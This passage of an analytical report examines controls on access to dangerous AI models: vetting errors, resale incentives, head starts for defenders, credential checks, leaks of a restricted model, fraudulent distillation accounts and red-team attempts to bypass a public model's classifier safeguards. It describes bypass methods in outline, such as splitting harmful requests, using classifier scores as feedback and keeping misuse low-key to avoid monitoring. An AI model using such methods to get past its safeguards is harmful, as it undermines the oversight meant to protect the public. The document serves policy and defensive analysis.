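A developer can lower *m* by vetting more strictly, but it will then reject more honest people. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) explains the problem with a standard medical example, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, about 100 healthy people will test positive, though only one person is ill. The paper's system for detecting malicious computer commands produced far more false alarms than its designers expected because such commands are so rare.

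Vetting has the same problem. Let *π* be the share of applicants who are malicious and *f* the share of honest applicants whom reviewers wrongly reject. The number of honest people rejected for each malicious one is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{(1-m)\pi}.$$

The table gives this ratio for a rule that admits 5% of malicious applicants. The inputs are invented, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the real ones.

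| Malicious share of applicants | 1% of honest applicants rejected | 5% rejected | 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 53 | 210 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 21 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Employers who screen staff for spies face similar numbers. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) imagines an agency that gives lie-detector tests to 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and sets the test to catch 80% of the spies. The agency would catch eight spies and miss two. If the test also failed 5% of loyal staff (an assumed rate), the agency would wrongly suspect about 500 people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes the resulting choice between damaging the careers of many loyal employees and paying for long investigations to find the few real threats.

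A vetting rule can be worthwhile even if it rejects many more honest applicants than malicious ones. A rule that rejects 53 honest applicants for each malicious one is worthwhile if a malicious user would do more than 53 times as much harm as an honest user suffers from being rejected. If 10% of rejected malicious applicants get the variant anyway, the threshold rises to about 58. A substitute doesn't necessarily change the threshold much, because honest applicants can use it too. Vetting might easily be worthwhile for a variant that could help someone make a dangerous virus, but it might not be for one that helps with petty fraud.

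Developers can also improve the ratio by collecting better information. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) compared ways to choose which sanctions alerts get a second review, using public sanctions lists and Turkish variants of names. Escalating every alert missed nobody but sent 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000 to the second reviewer. A strict rule about dates cut this to 24.4 but missed 49.1% of the customers who were on the list. Another rule escalated the same number of innocent customers and missed 1.8%. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model, missed 1.5% and escalated 0.6 innocent customers per 1,000.

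Making vetting stricter therefore doesn't necessarily make it better. But vetting for AI access is harder than sanctions screening, because sanctions screeners can check names against an existing list, and there is no list of the people who will misuse a model.

Reviewers may look for warning signs, but each sign they add can flag more honest applicants. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) tested a screening system on census records of 30,162 people, using 15 indicators such as self-employment and long working hours. The data contained no real targets, so the paper treated every alert as false. As a simplified example, suppose each of 15 independent warning signs applies to a tenth of honest applicants. A rule that rejects anyone with at least one sign would reject 79% of them. A rule that requires three signs would reject only 18%, but would also let through any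 impostor who shows fewer than three.

### Why restricted versions invite resale

People who fail vetting, whether honest or not, may be willing to pay someone inside the tier for access. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) studied a similar problem with ordinary products in *Damaged Goods*. They argued that manufacturers sometimes deliberately damage some of their goods so that they can charge customers different prices, and noted that this can leave some people better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement).

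Suppose a program costs nothing to copy and has two potential buyers, a professional who values it at $100 and a hobbyist who values it at $40. At a single price, the seller earns the most by charging $100 and selling only to the professional. Now the seller adds a version without the professional features, worth $50 to the professional and $36 to the hobbyist, and charges $36 for it and $86 for the full version. The professional still buys the full version, for $14 less than before, and the hobbyist buys the limited one. The seller earns $122 instead of $100.

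This works because the missing features matter much more to the professional. McAfee (2007) showed in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that selling a damaged version is unprofitable if every customer values it at the same fraction of the full product. For example, if the reduced program were worth half as much to both buyers, the seller could charge only $20 for it and $70 for the full version, and would earn $90.

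Fable, the public version of Anthropic's model, seems to meet the condition for a useful damaged good, since most users rarely ask it for anything hazardous, while a penetration tester loses much of what she wants. A company could therefore have commercial reasons to split a model into tiers even without safety reasons. But Mythos costs the same as Fable, so Anthropic isn't using the split to charge professionals more. *Price Discrimination and Competition* (Stole, 2007) defines price discrimination by comparing the ratio of two goods' prices with the ratio of their marginal costs. If the two models cost about the same to run, their equal prices don't meet that definition.

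Equal prices do not remove the incentive to resell, because excluded users can't buy Mythos at any official price. Let *V* be the value of the variant to an excluded user. If a free substitute gives him a fraction *s* of that value, he would pay at most (1 − *s*)*V* for the variant. An approved customer who pays *p* for access gains from reselling it if

$$(1-s)V - p > qF,$$

where *q* is the chance that the developer catches her and *F* is what she then loses.

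Suppose a month's access is worth $10,000 to an excluded user, a free substitute gives him 60% of that value, and an approved customer pays $200 for access. The excluded user would pay her up to $4,000, so she can make up to $3,800 by reselling. If she has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $76,000 to deter her. A security firm that relies on Mythos for its work could well lose that much, but someone who set up a false company only to resell access would lose very little.

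The formula for surviving harm treats diversion and substitutes as independent, but the resale condition links them. A better substitute lowers the price that excluded users will pay, which probably reduces diversion, but it also reduces the harm that the tier can prevent. A tier is most valuable when no substitute comes close to the restricted variant, which is also when the pressure to divert that variant is greatest.

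False positives add to this pressure. If vetting rejects 53 honest applicants for each malicious one, most potential customers for resold access may be honest. A reseller who serves them may also sell to the malicious one, so stricter vetting could lower *m* and raise *d*. A developer could reduce demand for resold access by admitting more honest applicants or by offering them a limited service that meets their needs.

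Buyers can sometimes restore a damaged product without a reseller. McAfee gives the example of a DVD player on which Sharp hid a button from buyers of the cheaper model. This let Sharp manufacture essentially one player and sell two sets of features. A buyer who found the button would presumably have the better player. Fable has the same weakness. Building two versions from one model is cheap, but it leaves the restricted capability inside the public version.

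### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access, a proposal from 2025, would distribute AI models so that cyber defenders gain more from them than attackers. A developer would promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, use tiers for more dangerous ones, and by default give only a few selected defenders access to the most dangerous. It would choose defenders by how well they could use and protect a model, and by how many other people depend on their work. The maker of a popular operating system, whose fixes protect millions of users, would come before a small business.

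The case for the proposal depends partly on the claim that defenders benefit from getting a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim with a mathematical game. An AI company first decides how many weeks to restrict a new model to defenders. A defender and an attacker then race to find flaws in software. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on the model it has.

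The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use it every week on unpatched systems. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also locate the flaw by comparing the new program with the old one. Landolt and colleagues solved the game by working backwards from the last of 48 weeks, finding each side's best move at every stage.

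When both sides had the same model, better models barely helped the defender. When both moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's score, which falls by one for each week of attack on a completely unpatched system, improved only from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was one generation behind with Claude Opus 4.6, the score improved to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26.

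The success rates in the paper can be used to calculate the average time each side needs. When both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks to build an exploit for a flaw, and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, building the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks, so the head start turns the defender's three-week disadvantage into a lead of about a week and a half. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender would be ahead even without a head start, at about 35 weeks to the attacker's 39. The attacker's advantage therefore comes partly from how much the newer models improved at writing exploits, and not only from the defender's extra steps.

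In the game applied to the release of Mythos Preview, the best period for defenders to have the model to themselves before everyone gets it is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to fix, but only 12 weeks if there is one. The best length also depends on how much the company loses by delaying release. Landolt and colleagues could not measure that loss, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited delay is best. Their choice affects the recommended length but not the benefit to defenders.

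The success rates are uncertain too. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert and estimate the rates from test results. They reran the game with 150 random variations for each new model, and a head start was best in 80% to 95% of them. These variations account for disagreement among the five simulated experts, but not for any mistake they all share.

The game also assumes that no attacker gets the new model during the head start. If Mythos Preview leaked to the attacker on the first day, he would be in the same position as after a public release, and the defender would gain nothing. A rival model could also close the gap, so the usefulness of a 168-day head start depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. The game supports early access followed by general release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began roughly this way, but a permanent split between Fable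 and Mythos is a different policy.

Some practical evidence suggests that early access helps. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla could ship repairs to its own browser, while a hospital with old equipment and few security staff might learn of just as many flaws and be unable to fix them.

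One of the main objections to differential access is that organisations that are already secure qualify first, while water companies, schools and hospitals fall further behind. Supporters reply that developers should favour software suppliers and security firms whose work protects weaker organisations, or provide finished services to organisations that can't safely run the model. Others object that a selective programme may exclude independent researchers, whose work has long benefited cybersecurity. Supporters suggest publishing the criteria for access and letting these researchers work in controlled environments. This would help some of them, although the developer would still decide who gets access.

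Defenders who are given access also become valuable targets. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organisation had an independent 0.2% chance of leaking access in a year. A programme with 50 organisations would then have a 9.5% chance of at least one leak, and one with 200, the size that Glasswing reached in June, would have a 33% chance. One stolen account would not supply every attacker, but adding defenders increases both the benefits of the programme and the number of places from which access can leak. Supporters of differential access propose stricter security checks for the most powerful models. These checks lower the risk at each organisation but exclude those with weak security.

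### Checking users by subject

Many users need only one kind of sensitive information. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes dividing such information into categories and checking a user's credentials for each one. In the paper's biology example, anyone could ask basic questions. Users would have to verify their identity to get protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and would need a biosafety certificate to ask about the surface proteins of viruses. The certificate would not give them access to hacking tools.

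Wybitul is particularly concerned about attackers who split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. A model would refuse to explain how to help a virus evade the immune system, but it might explain which parts of viral proteins human antibodies recognise. Under his proposal, the model would also refuse the second question unless the user had the right credentials. Rewording the question would not help an attacker without them, as long as the system still recognised the subject.

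Recognising the subject is a technical problem. A company could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but it might need dozens. It could also use classifiers, but these are often less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit that gap. Wybitul also suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own part of the model. The company would check the user's permission whenever that part became active, and an attacker who kept it inactive would also lose access to the knowledge. Nobody had tested this design when he proposed it.

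Some harmful knowledge may be hard to separate from harmless knowledge, because harmless work also needs every piece of it. Certificates may be hard to get or not exist in some countries, and classifiers will sometimes misclassify harmless questions. Wybitul's answer to these concerns depends on what the model does now.

Wybitul argues that verification can only help legitimate users where a model already refuses a request, since they can either accept the refusal or prove that they qualify. This is right about their convenience, but safety could still get worse because verification creates approved users whom adversaries can impersonate. Wybitul says companies can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but the few who pass may be the most skilled.

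Wybitul accepts that verification makes legitimate users worse off when it is required for requests that a model now answers, but he argues that this burden is small for dangerous pathogens. He estimates that even a badly designed system that required verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of requests. He compares this with an existing set of safety classifiers that wrongly refused about 0.5% of requests.

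The 0.85% figure comes from one million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude. Wybitul counted those whose topic labels contained terms such as "virus", "genom" or "neuro". Because these terms also cover subjects other than pathogens, the figure may overstate the number of relevant conversations. The sample also leaves out companies that connect their own software to the model. More importantly, the figure is an average over all users, and these topics could make up most of a virologist's requests. She would need to verify herself only once. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs less than $2, but a biosafety certificate is far harder to get.

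Wybitul recognises that linking people's identities to sensitive questions risks surveillance and leaks, and he recommends clear privacy policies and monitoring tools that protect privacy. He also suggests that companies review applicants by hand where no suitable certificate exists. Manual review would make the system fairer, but it brings back the problem of judging applicants' intentions from the documents they supply.

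The benefits also depend on what an unverified user can find elsewhere. Many of the individual facts are presumably in textbooks and journals, so *s* may be high for any single question. A model that chooses the right facts, combines them and corrects the user's mistakes is much harder to replace. Checking credentials for this extended help may therefore prevent more harm than checking them for individual facts.

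### Tiers run by public bodies

Under Wybitul's proposal, companies would define the categories and choose the checks, with expert advice. Toh and Jain propose a three-tier system in which public or independent bodies would set the rules. They consider letting developers classify their own models, which is quick but lacks independent checks, and letting regulators set legal thresholds, which is slow and imprecise. They prefer certification by an independent body such as a national AI safety institute, with an international organisation setting common standards.

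The certifier would rate each AI system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}.$$

A developer could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. A less capable model could reach the top tier if it can act for long periods without supervision, obtain resources or create other agents.

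Using the highest of the four ratings makes it harder to overlook a dangerous system but produces more false alarms. If each rating had an independent 5% chance of wrongly placing a system in the top tier, 18.5% of systems would end up there by mistake. The rule classifies systems, not applicants. Toh and Jain would give vetted organisations access to the top tier, but they don't specify a test for telling an honest organisation from a false one, so their proposal doesn't determine *m*.

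Toh and Jain's proposal includes a mathematical limit on how widely a developer may share a system. The limit becomes stricter as capability, autonomy and possible consequences increase, and looser as the system proves safer. They build this relationship in as a requirement, although they call it a prediction of their model. They do not estimate how strict the limit should be at any level of capability. Their equation for risk also leaves out substitutes, so it could require strict controls on a system even when anyone can download an equally capable one.

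Toh and Jain concede that restricting the best models concentrates power in fewer hands. To limit this, they propose keeping the middle tier broad and giving vetted researchers and auditors access to the top one. They also accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish powerful models anyway. They say tiers would make both rarer and harder, and that regulators would have to cooperate across borders. Cooperation matters because a single country that allows the release of a comparable open-weight model can raise *s* for users everywhere.

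## Recorded cases of restricted AI models reaching the wrong users

Recorded leaks show how outsiders get restricted models, what they do with them and how long access can last. No public record gives the true value of *d*, the share of rejected people who get the restricted variant anyway. The best-known leak, from April 2026, involved Claude Mythos Preview.

### The Mythos Preview case

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes The Verge, which dates the first access to 7 April.

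The group reportedly got in through a system that Anthropic reserves for its outside vendors. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined this person's access with information that hackers had earlier taken from another company. On this account, none of Anthropic's chosen partners did anything wrong, and choosing them more carefully could not have prevented the leak, because the contractor was never an applicant.

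Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. According to VKTR, a technology news site, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

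The claim that the group did no harm rests on Bloomberg's unnamed source, who said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. Jungco, citing TechCrunch, writes that the group relied partly on the access of a contractor's employee whom Bloomberg interviewed. If that employee was the source, he or she had an obvious reason to describe the use as harmless. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but little evidence of how it had used the model in the previous two weeks.

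The leak lasted at least those two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the date access ended is not public.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic noticed the group before a journalist asked about it. Anthropic mentioned only a report in its statement, though it may have known more than it disclosed. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reported that the group kept to simple tasks to avoid attention. Monitoring for attacks would probably miss someone using a hacking model for ordinary work. Checking who was using the model would have been more likely to detect the group.

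If the source is right, these users were acting out of curiosity. Jungco describes their forum, on the chat service Discord, as a community that seeks out unreleased AI models. Such people are usually easy to deter, but one member of this group already had some insider access. Anthropic's public warnings about Mythos didn't deter the group, though they may not have attracted it either, since it looked for unreleased models in general.

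David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. His first point is sound, and the contractor's role strengthens it because vendors' staff add to the number of people who could leak access. His second is a guess, because although a foreign intelligence service could certainly recruit an insider, nobody has published evidence that one did so here.

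Landolt and colleagues' argument for giving defenders a head start assumes that no attacker has the new model yet. According to Bloomberg, outsiders had access to Mythos Preview on the first day, and the defenders kept their lead only because this group wasn't interested in attacking anyone.

### Fraudulent, stolen and resold accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It claimed that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions (Fortune, 2026). The accounts gave the companies the same Claude that ordinary customers use, not a more permissive variant, but Anthropic had meant to exclude these users altogether.

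A larger campaign followed within months. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is nearly twice as many exchanges as the three earlier campaigns produced together.

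Such accounts are hard to spot, probably because each one sends so few messages. Over 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to 640,000 a day, but across 25,000 accounts that is only about 26 a day each, which a busy programmer could easily send. A typical account might have looked normal by itself, so Anthropic presumably had to notice what thousands of accounts had in common to find the campaign.

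All of this is Anthropic's version of events. Anthropic detected both sets of accounts, attributed them to rivals, and has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. The harm is also hard to measure. Anthropic said in the letter that distillation helps China catch up with Mythos Preview, but nobody outside the accused companies can easily tell how much of their models' ability came from Claude.

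Resale explains part of the February case. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said in February that the three companies had used commercial services that resell access there. According to Anthropic, one of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, who may have had ordinary uses for Claude. A region-wide ban, like a false positive in vetting, shuts out legitimate users, and their demand keeps resellers in business.

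In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it calls Storm-2139. The complaint, which Microsoft made public in January 2025, alleges that the group used stolen customer credentials to enter the company's Azure OpenAI service, built software to evade its safeguards, and sold access to other people. Microsoft said it had discovered the activity in July 2024. In February 2025, it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as developers of the tools.

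Microsoft's case is the only one with known victims. The company said users of the service had made sexual images of celebrities and others without their consent. The credentials were stolen from legitimate customers, so stricter checks at sign-up would have made no difference. Anthropic's expiring API keys address credential theft more directly, because a stolen key soon stops working.

These cases are better evidence about lightly checked accounts than about the strictest tiers. Distilling a model requires millions of answers, and so a great many accounts. Creating 25,000 accounts that could each pass Anthropic's check for Red Team Access would be far more expensive than creating 25,000 lightly checked ones. Strict vetting is therefore probably better at preventing mass extraction than at keeping out a single determined attacker, who needs only one account to get a working exploit.

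Outsiders are not reported to have obtained the model's weights in any of these cases, unlike with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, so the developers could still close the accounts.

### Attempts to bypass Fable's safeguards

People who can't get access to Mythos can try to make Fable behave like it. Fable 5 has a two-stage defence against requests for help with hacking, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The first stage checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on any request the first stage flags.

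Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes that breaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The table gives the main results of attempts to do so, as SC Media reports them.

| Who tried | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal bypass; two bypasses for specific, simpler tasks |
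| Participants in a private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| 10a Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, using Opus 4.8 behind an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited a flaw in Firefox; no universal bypass |
| UK AI Security Institute, using the final launch version | A few hours, then about two days in all | A bypass for single requests, then for some multi-step actions; no complete long attack |
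| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | 5.4% success, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |

The public bounty found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. This is reassuring, but the number of attempts makes the bounty look more thorough than it was. The 100,000 attempts were made in 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, so many were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones. Two attempts succeeded, or one in 50,000, but a skilled attacker wouldn't necessarily need that many tries.

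The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed only a few hours to get Fable to answer single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. It then extended the method until Fable would use software tools to take several malicious steps in a row, but it did not get Fable to complete a long attack. The Institute warned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods, so the hours it spent don't measure how robust Fable is and can't be compared with its tests of other models.

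Government testers may also have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. Anthropic writes that in earlier work it gave British and American government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores. A tester who sees a score fall after rewording a request knows he is getting closer, while an ordinary user sees only whether the system blocked him. If the Institute had similar help with Fable 5, an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But a criminal group can keep trying for months, while the Institute had about two days.

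Two companies tested Fable's safeguards on Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This is a fair test of whether the safeguards notice an attack, but it doesn't show how much damage a successful attacker could do with Fable. Trajectory Labs' exploit is therefore evidence that someone with five days and custom software could get past an earlier version, but it is weak evidence about the product Anthropic released.

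Anthropic's automated attacker could go back a few steps whenever the safeguards blocked it and try another approach. Even so, it succeeded about a tenth as often as it did against Opus 4.8. Most of its tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen anyone bypass the released system's safeguards on more complex and realistic tasks. The experiment may also overstate what a real attacker could do, since a human might review an account that triggered so many blocks.

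According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours testing the models before launch without finding a universal bypass. Soon after the release, people claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. When a researcher said in June that he had broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of his examples came from other models and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. SecurityWeek's Kovacs reports that the company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it could find only misuse it knew how to recognise.

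Researchers at Amazon found another bypass that month, which led to a temporary US export order, though Anthropic said weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the resulting update and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. This is an outside judgement, but Anthropic reported it.

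### Judging how serious a bypass is

A simple count of bypasses doesn't measure their severity, which ranges from a trick that yields one harmless answer to one that turns Fable into Mythos. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A minor bypass unlocks only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution and that are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks many. In June, Anthropic classed every bypass of Fable 5 reported until then as minor.

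With its Glasswing partners, Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Someone who assesses a bypass scores four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find the method.

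The sum of the scores determines the level. Assessors may raise the level but can't lower it. If a bypass gives an attacker nothing new, assessors stop at the first question and record a zero.

Anthropic illustrates that first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been severe if it had let a model discover the flaw before anyone else could. The same bypass would score zero today, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

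This is a sensible way to estimate the harm that a bypass adds, but it means that scores can fall while the safeguards stay the same. If open-weight models become as good at hacking as Fable, a bypass of Fable will score lower, and a year without severe bypasses could be due more to better substitutes than to better classifiers. Scores also depend on the assessor's knowledge of what other models can do, and assessors may know little about the newest ones.

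The change of scale makes later results hard to compare with earlier ones. In June, Anthropic reported no *universal* bypass of Fable 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported no evidence of a *critical* bypass of Fable 5.1. The September statement would still be true if testers had found a "high" bypass, the next level down on Anthropic's scale.

Fable 5.1 also lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, including some searches that Fable 5 aimed to block. Someone who got Fable 5 to run one of those searches in June might have reported it as a bypass, but Fable 5.1 allows it. Fewer reported bypasses could therefore mean that the safeguards are stronger or that they forbid less.

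There is also less independent evidence about the newer version. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic arranged other outside tests of the 5.1 models but did not give them to the UK AI Security Institute before release. The Institute had got further with the launch version of Fable 5 than the other testers in the table, so leaving it out removed the check most likely to find a weakness in time to fix it before release.

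### Why known cases can't give a leak rate

The Mythos Preview leak became public because someone told a reporter about it and demonstrated the model. People who have used a model harmlessly are more likely to do this than criminals or spies, who would lose their access and perhaps their freedom. Known leaks may therefore look less harmful than leaks in general. The known cases of fraudulent accounts are similarly biased toward large campaigns. Anthropic found some involving millions of exchanges, but a single impostor who asks a few well-chosen questions leaves much less evidence.

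Many leaks may have occurred even if few are public. For example, if each leak had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, 30 leaks would produce at most one public case about 18% of the time. The single known leak of Mythos Preview could be the only one or one of many.

The number of attempts is also missing, and *d* is a proportion, so it can't be calculated without that number. News reports that one group got Mythos Preview would be identical whether a thousand people had tried, in which case the controls worked well, or only that group had, in which case the controls failed completely. The data on safeguard bypass are somewhat better because testers record their attempts, but testers may differ from real attackers in skill, patience and what they are willing to risk.

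Finally, nobody can compare the leak with what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. An open release would have produced no unauthorised users, since nobody would have needed permission, but it could have caused far more harm than a leak to a few people. The leak shows that the restriction was imperfect, but whether it was worthwhile depends heavily on what people could already do with models that anyone can download.

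## Labels and licences on models anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or withdraw it, so labels are almost the only control left. The developer can publish warnings, set licence terms and decide who gets the first copies.

### From warnings to gated downloads

The weakest measure is a warning in the model's documentation, which people can ignore or never open. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, has a standard "Not For All Audiences" label for sensitive material. The label puts a notice in front of the model's page, but visitors can dismiss it and download the model.

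A licence with use restrictions adds a legal obligation. The original licence for Stable Diffusion, for example, lists forbidden uses, such as exploiting children, and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass the restrictions on. To enforce such a licence, the developer has to find the offender and take legal action, but the developer is unlikely to find someone who runs the model at home.

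Even businesses that operate in public break these licences. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 websites whose services ran on "uncensored" models, which answer requests that most models refuse. Of the 98 uncensored models behind these sites, 25 had licences that barred commercial use, and 25 of the sites used such a model commercially. These figures don't show how often people break licences, because nobody can count the firms that read one and chose another model. But a ban on commercial use is fairly easy to check, much easier than a ban on malicious use.

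Click-through terms require users to accept the conditions, and usually to log in and give contact details, before they can download the model. The developer gets a list of names, some of which may be false, and users can't easily claim they never saw the terms. In a gated download with manual approval, the developer reviews each request and can refuse it. Toh and Jain would allow gated downloads in their middle tier and leave the less capable models in that tier open under use-restricted licences.

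A login requirement on one copy of a model doesn't restrict access to other copies. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, points out that people who re-upload a model to Hugging Face don't necessarily require the login that the original developer required. Anyone who wants to avoid the login can look for a copy without it.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried manual approval with LLaMA, a family of text models that it announced on 24 February 2023. The models had 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for the weights, and Meta decided each case individually. The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

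About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, which lets downloaders share a file with one another. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the LLaMA code. Meta asked websites to remove some copies and kept its application process, but it couldn't recall the model. Within another week or so, a programmer had released software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

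The leak probably came from someone with legitimate access. Stricter vetting would have reduced the number of approved researchers, but any one of them could still have leaked the weights, because each received a complete copy.

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. People still had to request the download and accept an acceptable use policy, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta had in effect moved from manual approval to click-through terms. The leak had made a research-only rule hard to maintain, but Meta also stood to gain if outside developers built on its models, so the leak may not have been the main reason for the change.

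There is little public evidence that the LLaMA leak caused serious harm, perhaps because the models were weak by current standards. Some harm may also have gone unnoticed.

### Counting deepfake variants

People have since uploaded thousands of variants that violate the intent of a website's rules, and often their wording. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted variants of image models that produce realistic pictures of particular people. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

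Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute also manually checked 15,349 variants of two popular image models. On Civitai, 1,884 of 10,191 (18%) depicted identifiable people, compared with 197 of 5,158 (4%) on Hugging Face. About 96% of these deepfake variants depicted women, and none of the documentation the researchers examined mentioned the depicted person's consent.

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages but didn't explicitly prohibit models that could make them. Hugging Face's clearer rule may have discouraged some uploads, but the comparison is weak evidence of this because the sites attract different users and the researchers used different criteria to select models from each.

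Only 46 of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "nsfw", a common warning for sexual content, while 4,998 had the tag "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders hid a model's purpose to stay within the site's terms. Other uploaders asked users not to make sexual images but took no technical steps to prevent it.

Active enforcement seems to work better. Civitai strictly prohibited realistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to make them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built to generate child sexual abuse material. A hosting site therefore has some control that the original developer has lost, although people can still exchange models privately.

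### Counting "uncensored" models

Three studies have counted uncensored text models on Hugging Face. The most recent is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, one of the companies that tested Fable's safeguards. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | How it found the models | Period | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Links between models and the data or models behind them | March 2022 to March 2025 | 11,598 | 15,461 per model on average |
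| Sokhansanj | Keywords such as "uncensored" | To 9 September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | 43.1 million in total |
| 10a Labs | Keywords and the pages of prolific uploaders | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not given |

These counts overlap, so they can't simply be added together. They are also based on different definitions of the models. Lin and colleagues included ordinary models whose makers had never trained them to refuse, such as Mistral-7B, which had almost 20 million downloads. Their average implies a total of about 179 million downloads. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of that, and none has "uncensored" in its name.

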